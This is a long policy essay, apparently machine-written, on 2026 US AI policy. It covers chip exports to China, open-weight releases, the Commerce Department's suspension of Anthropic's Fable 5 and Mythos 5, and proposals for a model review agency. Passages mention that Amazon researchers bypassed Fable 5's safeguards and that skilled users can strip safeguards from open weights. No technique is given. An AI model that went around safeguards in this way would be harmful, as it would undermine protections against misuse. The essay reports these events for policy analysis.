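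In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that chip exports to China had been "minimal" (quoted in AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). This was partly because China had set up its own approvals for the chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China.

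American officials had approved far more than that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts requests for Nvidia and AMD chips at 3.4 million and approvals at more than 879,000. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Mast, a Republican critic of the sales, accused Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

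Press reports also raise doubts about how carefully BIS checked the buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Beijing company that BIS had cleared to assemble H200 servers and that had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. A case-by-case policy depends on knowing who the customer is, so these reports call into question the main safeguard the administration had offered.

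According to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there had already left American control. It is not clear who owned them. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of this kind to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. If that covered all 600,000 chips, they would have sold for only $4,000 each, far below the usual price. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China, but did not say why.

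The chip sales to China failed as a way to spread American AI, because Beijing refused to let its companies depend on American chips. They also weakened the effort to withhold American technology, since some of China's strongest developers got chips they could not otherwise have bought legally. Supporters of nonproliferation had no particular reason to want the sales either.

### The rules and bills at the end of 2026

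BIS tightened its controls in the week that Nvidia stopped shipping. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS fears middlemen will pass them on to China. Many American companies that build data centres in those five countries are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments.

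This is mainly denial, but the exemption also encourages diffusion because it makes American cloud companies the easiest way for those countries to get advanced chips. Eighteen months after abandoning the Diffusion Rule, the administration was again licensing chips for some countries in the rule's middle group, though without a fixed quota.

Congress wants to go further. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling. Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden, told them that it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce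 Department to license remote access. Another part, the MATCH Act, would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, though McGuire said Congress had softened it.

The bill has a good chance of becoming law in some form because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The chip measures also gained support after revelations about a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information.

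A ban written into law would limit the president's freedom to trade chips for something else, as Trump did with the H200. Supporters of denial see this as an advantage, while those who favour leverage would lose a bargaining tool. The Blackwell ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older and which BIS can still license case by case.

### How large is the American lead in computing power?

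Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis of both companies' production plans that Anthropic cites. Another study it cites estimates that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if the United States tightens its controls. Anthropic says China is short of computing power mainly because its factories still lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

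The 4 percent figure compares Huawei with Nvidia, so it does not measure the gap between China and the United States. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Huawei is not China's only chipmaker. But the figure also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American side. The elevenfold figure is closer to what an official would want to know, but it is a forecast that assumes the government adopts policies like those Anthropic recommends.

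China's computing power can grow even as Huawei's share of output falls. If Nvidia's output tripled while Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would drop from 4 percent to 2 percent, but Chinese developers would have 50 percent more chips from Huawei. Supporters of supremacy would welcome the widening gap, while anyone worried about what a Chinese developer might train and publish would care more about the growth in supply.

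Huawei makes so little that even a small share of Nvidia's output would add a lot to China's computing power. If Nvidia sold 4 percent of its output to Chinese buyers in 2026, they would get as much computing power as Huawei makes all year. Smuggling could make a similar difference. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that Americans may not sell to China. These accusations and reports don't establish how many chips get through, and nobody outside the smuggling networks knows.

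Renting chips was a simpler way around the controls. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because the law covered selling a chip but not using one remotely. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not acted by May, when Anthropic published its paper. The November rule is meant to close the gap, although BIS will have to find out which customers a foreign data centre really serves.

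### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society, argues that export controls defeat their own purpose. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. This gives those suppliers guaranteed customers, money for research and thousands of engineers writing software for their chips. Over time, China becomes less dependent on the United States, and Washington has less to bargain with. Graylin thinks controls on chipmaking equipment have clearly sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, though these are still one or two generations behind. He would limit controls to real military threats and assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

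The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, published in August 2026, makes a similar argument about customers elsewhere. It argues that if the United States blocks legitimate foreign buyers, they will get AI from someone else, and that new suppliers tend to stay in business. The article mentions a Chinese model released in June that may have matched Mythos at hacking and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. If it means Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it overstates the model's hacking ability, which trailed that of the best closed models by months in AISI's tests. But if a Chinese developer can train a strong model entirely on Chinese chips, controls on American chips can only slow China down.

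Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national investment fund. This shows that the controls did not create the policy, but they may have made it more urgent, because before 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips even if their government wanted them to buy Chinese ones.

Anthropic also points out that leaders of top Chinese AI companies name the shortage of computing power as one of their main problems. One executive called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials' claims that the controls are useless, because the officials may hope to influence American policy. The executives may be biased too, since they want to buy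 the chips. But companies rarely advertise their weaknesses to investors and customers, so the executives' complaints are fairly good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies.

Graylin's best evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls. But most of the measurements described earlier put the gap at four months or more. It is hard to tell what the gap would have been without controls, since distillation, smuggling and rented chips all helped Chinese developers keep up. If they kept up partly by evading the controls, that is a reason to enforce the controls better as well as to doubt them.

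The H200 case weakens the claim that selling chips would keep China dependent. When Washington offered a much better chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own industry. Chinese leaders had perhaps learned from four years of controls not to rely on American suppliers. If so, the controls did push China towards self-sufficiency, but lifting them in 2026 did not reverse the effect.

Controls on chipmaking equipment partly address this problem. Huawei may have eager customers and plenty of money, but it cannot make many advanced chips without the machines. This is why supporters of denial care about the MATCH Act as much as the Blackwell ban. But Dutch and Japanese companies make many of these machines, so their governments would have to accept lost sales too.

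The choice also depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. A control that delays China by three years but leaves it with a strong chip industry in 2035 looks good to someone who expects the decisive period to end by 2030, and much worse to someone who expects steady competition for decades. In 2024, Winter-Levy found the same disagreement about timing between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion.

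### Chip limits and the person who downloads a model

Chip controls work best against someone who needs a great many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 33 trillion trillion operations to train. An H200 can do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second in theory and perhaps 400 trillion in a real training run. A developer with 10,000 H200s, about as many as several Chinese companies had each obtained by November, could train a model of that size in a little over three months. If controls cut its supply to 1,000, the same run would take more than two and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

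A criminal group that downloads the finished model does not have to repeat any of this work. A single server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) if they are stored in compressed form. The group could rent such a server for a few days, or run a smaller model on a home computer. Controls that took away nine-tenths of a rival's chips would barely hinder the group.

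The November rule on remote access has the same limitation. Whether it applies depends on where a customer or its parent company is headquartered, which is a poor guide to what the customer is doing. A Chinese company training a harmless translation model may fall under it, while a gang that rents a server through a European front company probably will not. Having cloud companies check for suspicious use would be more relevant to the gang but would do little to slow China.

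Withholding chips can still help nonproliferation indirectly by giving defenders more time. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and with fewer chips they may take longer to publish one with a given dangerous ability. Anthropic adds that distillation also needs computing power, so a tighter chip supply would make copying harder.

A chip shortage could also have the opposite effect, by making it more attractive for a Chinese developer to publish its weights. People who download a model supply their own chips, whereas a company that keeps its model private has to provide chips for every customer. Graylin instead attributes Chinese companies' openness to ordinary business motives. Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Nobody has shown how much the chip shortage influences these decisions.

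### Should American companies publish their weights?

The American Conservative calls for American AI to spread abroad much as American operating systems and cloud computing did. American companies can spread much of their AI without publishing weights, because most customers only need answers from a hosted model.

Some customers want their own copy of a model. A hospital may not want to send patient records abroad, and a government may not want to rely on a service that the US government could switch off. Open models can also be much cheaper. If American companies don't offer good open models, these customers will use Chinese ones, as many already do. Graylin reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models built from them. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, were Chinese.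 The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is also Chinese.

China's share of the market is smaller than these numbers suggest. A download may be a student's experiment, and OpenRouter attracts users looking for low prices. Anthropic notes that businesses still use closed frontier models more than Chinese open ones. But the numbers show that many developers will choose a Chinese model when it is good and cheap.

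Several groups therefore want stronger American open models. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", and Graylin thinks American developers should release models comparable to China's. The Center for a New American Security's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends that the government help build a range of "safe and secure" American open-weight models so that Chinese companies do not take the market. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Winter-Levy, went further and argued that open models would bring American and Western AI "absolute global dominance".

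It is less clear how much influence a developer gains by publishing a model. Graylin himself points out that Chinese developers cannot track in detail how people use their open models. They also cannot threaten to cut anyone off. The publisher's influence is less direct: engineers learn its tools, companies design products around its model, and some may later pay for its cloud services or prefer chips that run the model well. That could be valuable over many years, but it gives Washington nothing to withdraw in a crisis.

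But the developer cannot recall released weights, and CNAS acknowledges that skilled users can remove the safeguards, which makes "safe and secure" a difficult standard to meet. Because training the model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, the developer also has to make sure that it lacks dangerous abilities, for example by leaving certain material out of its training data. Keeping out knowledge of particular pathogens is easier than keeping out hacking ability, because a model that is very good at fixing software will usually be good at finding flaws in it.

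Supporters of release can reply that the danger of a new model depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have. For example, Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, was well behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. An attacker looking for the most capable downloadable model would choose Kimi, so Ergo probably adds little danger. But a business that wanted the most capable open model would choose Kimi too, so Ergo would have to compete on price, convenience or the appeal of an American supplier.

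The central difficulty with using open models to compete is that an American model clearly better than the Chinese ones would win many users but would also give every criminal group a better model than it had before. A clearly worse model is fairly safe to publish but will win far fewer users.

Judging each release by what it adds can also mislead. Suppose every new open model gives an attacker 5 percent more help than the best one already available. Each developer can honestly argue that its release changes little, but after fifteen releases attackers have about twice as much help as at the start. American and Chinese companies could bring this about by releasing models to keep up with each other, even if neither makes a reckless decision.

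The argument would change if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work. Anthropic sees them moving that way, and The American Conservative cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. The article treats this as a mistake that America should exploit by spreading its own AI more widely. Withholding the models would be very good news for someone worried about rogue actors, because the most capable downloadable models would improve more slowly. An American company that then published a model as good as the withheld Chinese ones could no longer say that attackers already had something similar.

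A developer could reduce the risk by first offering a model only as a hosted service, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights months later. It could even wait until a Chinese company had published an equally capable model, so that its own release added almost no danger. But by then, many of the users it hoped to win would already have downloaded the Chinese model.

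## Who should be allowed to use the most dangerous models?

Until spring 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves who could use the models they hosted. By the end of June, the Commerce Department was keeping a list of organisations that could use one of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was delaying a full launch at the government's request.

| From (2026) | Who could use Anthropic's strongest models |
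|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | Up to about 200 organisations, as new ones met its security requirements (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5, with strict safeguards) and a small number of chosen partners (Mythos 5, with fewer) |
| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, though some partners kept Mythos Preview |
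| 26 June | US organisations on a government list (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) and the listed US organisations (Mythos 5) |

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it also announced Project Glasswing, a programme to share the model with people who defend important software. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions one flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

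The company limited access to a dangerous ability and used the delay to strengthen defences, which is close to what the nonproliferation framing recommends. The announcement also appealed to the supremacy framing, calling such abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It favoured those whose software many others depend on, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

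Two hundred organisations are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A wider programme would protect more software, but every extra user is another account that a criminal could steal to reach the model. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because partners would pay for the model once the free credits ran out. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run this kind of work.

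### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the order on advanced AI that he had put off in May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

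A developer may ask whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. The rejected May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

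Much of the order concerns resilience. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can divide the work of finding and patching flaws, and it asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get good security tools. It does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing this way anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines to take part may still lose out on government contracts or early access to other companies' models. They also see some continuity with President Biden, who got leading developers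 to promise safety testing in 2023.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards and passes many questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. On 2 June Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. So officials had some reason to wonder how well the new safeguards worked.

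Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive told officials that the bypass was narrow. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not mentioned a national security threat before. The administration says Anthropic failed to take the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

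On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Export controls normally apply to everyone who sells a listed item, but BIS can use such a letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. To send one, BIS does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

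The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The government treated access from outside the country as an ordinary export. For foreign persons inside the country, the letter relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats a release of controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

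Americans could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic could not quickly tell who was American. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people register for such services with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. With the order already in force, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers.

The shutdown also affected people who weren't suspected of anything. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited into Glasswing, learned that it would not get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. They argued that attackers could find comparable capabilities elsewhere and that the order had taken tools away from defenders, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us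 all safer*.

### From a ban to a list of trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted.

The meaning of "trusted partner" had changed within three months. Anthropic had picked the first partners itself. The order of 2 June proposed that companies and officials choose them together, and three weeks later a cabinet secretary had the final say. The listed organisations were also American, although Anthropic's programme had already reached more than 15 countries.

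That same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, and argues that a voluntary programme is not really voluntary once the government has shown what it can do to a company. The centre is a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, but others made the same argument. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system as a licensing regime in all but name.

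The Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, which makes the model less useful to ordinary users and some defenders. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

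Anthropic says the bypass was never very dangerous. It reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. It also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a national security risk. But this account comes from a company defending its product, and the government has not published the evidence behind its decision.

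Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are now drafting a common scale for rating such bypasses. They propose to rate each bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. An agreed scale would have helped in June, when officials and the company disagreed about whether the finding was serious. But developers have an interest in low scores, so someone else should probably do the scoring.

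### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the government's use of these powers unprecedented in several respects.

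The government first has to show that the model is controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not name any item for which people need Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Model weights would be a clearer case, but the administration had removed the only specific control on them when it dropped the Diffusion Rule.

It is harder still to show that answering a question releases the technology. Someone who uses a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress that June, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought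 BIS lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that a customer can take much of a model's ability by distilling it. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine turns into object code that people can barely read. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. According to the essay, there is no obvious reason to treat the laborious copying of an AI model differently.

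The government has defenders. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Its author, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, has suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Just Security gives examples, such as a user abroad who gets a model to write missile-guidance code. This would be a good basis for controlling particular answers, but the June letter covered every use of the two models, including a foreigner's request for help with a recipe.

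In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for acting first, which is that export law has always covered intangible technology and that officials who fear a serious leak should stop it before they settle the technical questions. The need for speed is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress granted this one.

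Another difficulty is that the letter applied to foreigners from every country, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns only particular countries. On the whole, the critics have the better argument about ordinary customers. The government's case is much stronger for foreign employees who can access the weights, since even the Harvard essay accepts that such access is probably a release.

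No court has settled any of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company that employs developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint said the government had exceeded its powers under both export law and emergency-powers law. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. A Spencer Fane lawyer says in the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

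BIS has not given up the power either. In July its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. Asked what would happen if a developer did not volunteer for review, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

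### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Staff from large technology companies discussed it at the White House the next day. By mid-October the administration had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

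Three people familiar with the policy told reporters that the review would apply to the best closed models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The order itself contains no such exemption, since it defines a covered model by its hacking ability alone.

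Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models for an American review, so the exemption mainly affects American companies that publish weights. For someone who wants to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, open-weight models need review before release more than closed models do. Anthropic could fix Fable 5 after its release, but reviewing an open-weight model is useful only before it is released.

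The exemption has a practical defence. Open-weight models have been some months behind closed ones, so officials should already have seen similar abilities in a closed model by the time a company publishes an open one. Review would also slow American developers trying to win users from Chinese open models. But this defence works only while open models stay behind, and an American company could decide to publish one as capable as the best closed models. A threshold based on ability would have exempted the weaker open models and still caught an exceptionally strong one.

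### What each framing makes of the shutdown

Lutnick's letter gave a reason that fits the supremacy framing. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. But the letter was prompted by a weakness in the safeguards, which would worry supporters of nonproliferation more because any user might exploit it. The government then divided users by nationality, which doesn't address either concern very well, since the letter let an American criminal legally use Fable 5 but not the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

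The wide ban had one advantage over a ban on named countries, because Chinese companies could no longer get access through middlemen in places such as Singapore. But the middlemen could also have used American accounts, and R Street notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing answers on to a foreigner. Only the total shutdown, which the letter did not require, closed every route.

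From a nonproliferation point of view, the value of the shutdown depends on how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. If it gave anyone the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, an immediate shutdown was right, even if it was very disruptive. If Anthropic's tests are sound, attackers could get the same help from a model they could download, and the order protected nobody. In a bipartisan letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo and three other House members asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Officials could not have known everything on the first evening, and a pause of two or three days to run tests would have been easy to defend, but the public lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

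The delay gave defenders less time to use Mythos 5 before a similar model became available to everyone. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, 148 days after Mythos 5 came out. If defenders' head start is counted as those 148 days, the approved American organisations lost 14 of them, or nearly a tenth, and foreign partners lost more. The real loss was smaller for those who kept access to Mythos Preview, and many organisations were probably still patching flaws they had already found.

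People who want the United States to stay ahead can also disagree about the shutdown. Those who favour denial might welcome a new way to keep China away from hosted American models. Those who favour diffusion saw it damage the reputation of American AI. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and expects the loss of trust abroad to be hard to repair. The advertisement doesn't show that any customers left, and nobody has yet measured how many did. But foreign hospitals and banks now know that an American official can cut off their AI supplier on a Friday evening, and they can plan for it.

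Anthropic has since gone back to choosing users itself, though with more formal rules. On 6 October it replaced Glasswing's single group with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks, and moved the existing partners into a specialised level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how security professionals can apply. Selecting people by their work suits the nonproliferation framing far better than selecting them by nationality, but it also leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender.

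### Should Congress create a review agency?

Martijn Rasser, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks the United States has no trusted way to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous, and no option between doing nothing and shutting the model down. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, enough money and staff, and protections against control by the companies it oversees. The agency would apply the same process to every developer whose model raised comparable concerns. Over time, allied governments could accept each other's reviews, which might have spared the Europeans in June.

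Rasser argues that the existing system can already be made to serve the industry or the president, which is what many people fear would happen with such an agency. In June the government acted on one technology company's claim about another company's product without any public test of whether the claim was true. The Pentagon was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, so some observers saw the government's order as revenge. Rasser does not rely on that theory. He argues that even a sound technical case needs a fair process, and he does not want the agency to accept Anthropic's account on trust either.

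The James Madison Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, argues that any power to block a product will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It would rather have companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. This needs no new law, and companies have been doing something similar since 2024. But it offers no way to handle a developer that refuses, or a dispute like the one in June, when the government used an export control even though CAISI already existed.

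The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a model, and says another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But it worries that an administration making these decisions in secret could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to tell because the framework and the lists of partners are secret. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and a possible congressional override.

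Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, calls for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic may believe in such a power and also stand to gain from it, since a company that already spends heavily on safeguards could meet a strict standard more easily than a smaller competitor. This is one way capture happens, and Rasser's plan would need to guard against it.

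Rasser makes a good case that a public process would be better than private letters, because a company could see the accusation and answer it, and a court could check the result. But he has not shown that an agency would be independent. A president can choose its leaders and pressure its staff, and the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Congress would also have to decide what happens to the existing powers. If BIS could still send an "is informed" letter about a model that the new agency had cleared, a company would finish the review without knowing whether it could sell its product the next day.

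## What happens when the armed forces want what others are denied?

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, one reason he gave was that foreign military intelligence services might use them. That summer the National Security Agency (NSA), an American military intelligence service within the Pentagon, was testing whether an Anthropic model could break into well-protected foreign networks. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director also decides which new models the June executive order covers, so the official who judges how dangerous a model is runs an agency with strong reasons to want it.

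### Fix a flaw or keep it?

Spy agencies faced this conflict long before AI. Suppose the NSA discovers a flaw in Windows that nobody else knows about. It can tell Microsoft, which will write a fix that protects everyone who installs it. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to get into a foreign ministry's computers, which leaves hospitals in Ohio and offices in the Pentagon exposed. It can't do both for long, because the ministry runs the same software and can install the fix too.

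An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find or steal it. Suppose it holds 100 secret flaws, and each year outsiders independently find 10% of those they don't already know about. After three years they will know about 27 of them. If AI raises the yearly rate to 30%, they will know about 66. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a stockpile becomes more dangerous to the public, and less useful to its owner, as AI gets better at finding flaws. AI also makes it easier for the agency to find a replacement, so it gives up less when it reports a flaw. But an agency that expects every flaw to have a short life may want to use each one immediately, before it tells anybody.

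Someone who wants to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities will nearly always want the software flaw fixed. A fix stops criminals, spies and the NSA alike from exploiting it, which no export control can do. The choice is harder for someone who puts the American lead first, because a secret way into a rival's networks is part of that lead, but American banks, power companies and military bases depend on the same software.

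In November 2017 the White House published the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the rules American agencies use to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat. The NSA tells the other members, including the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce, State and Homeland Security, and each has five working days to say whether the flaw matters to it. Their representatives then consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it. If they can't agree, they vote, and an agency that objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council. They review the flaws they keep every year. Some flaws never reach this review board because an agreement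 with a foreign government or a company forbids the agency to share them.

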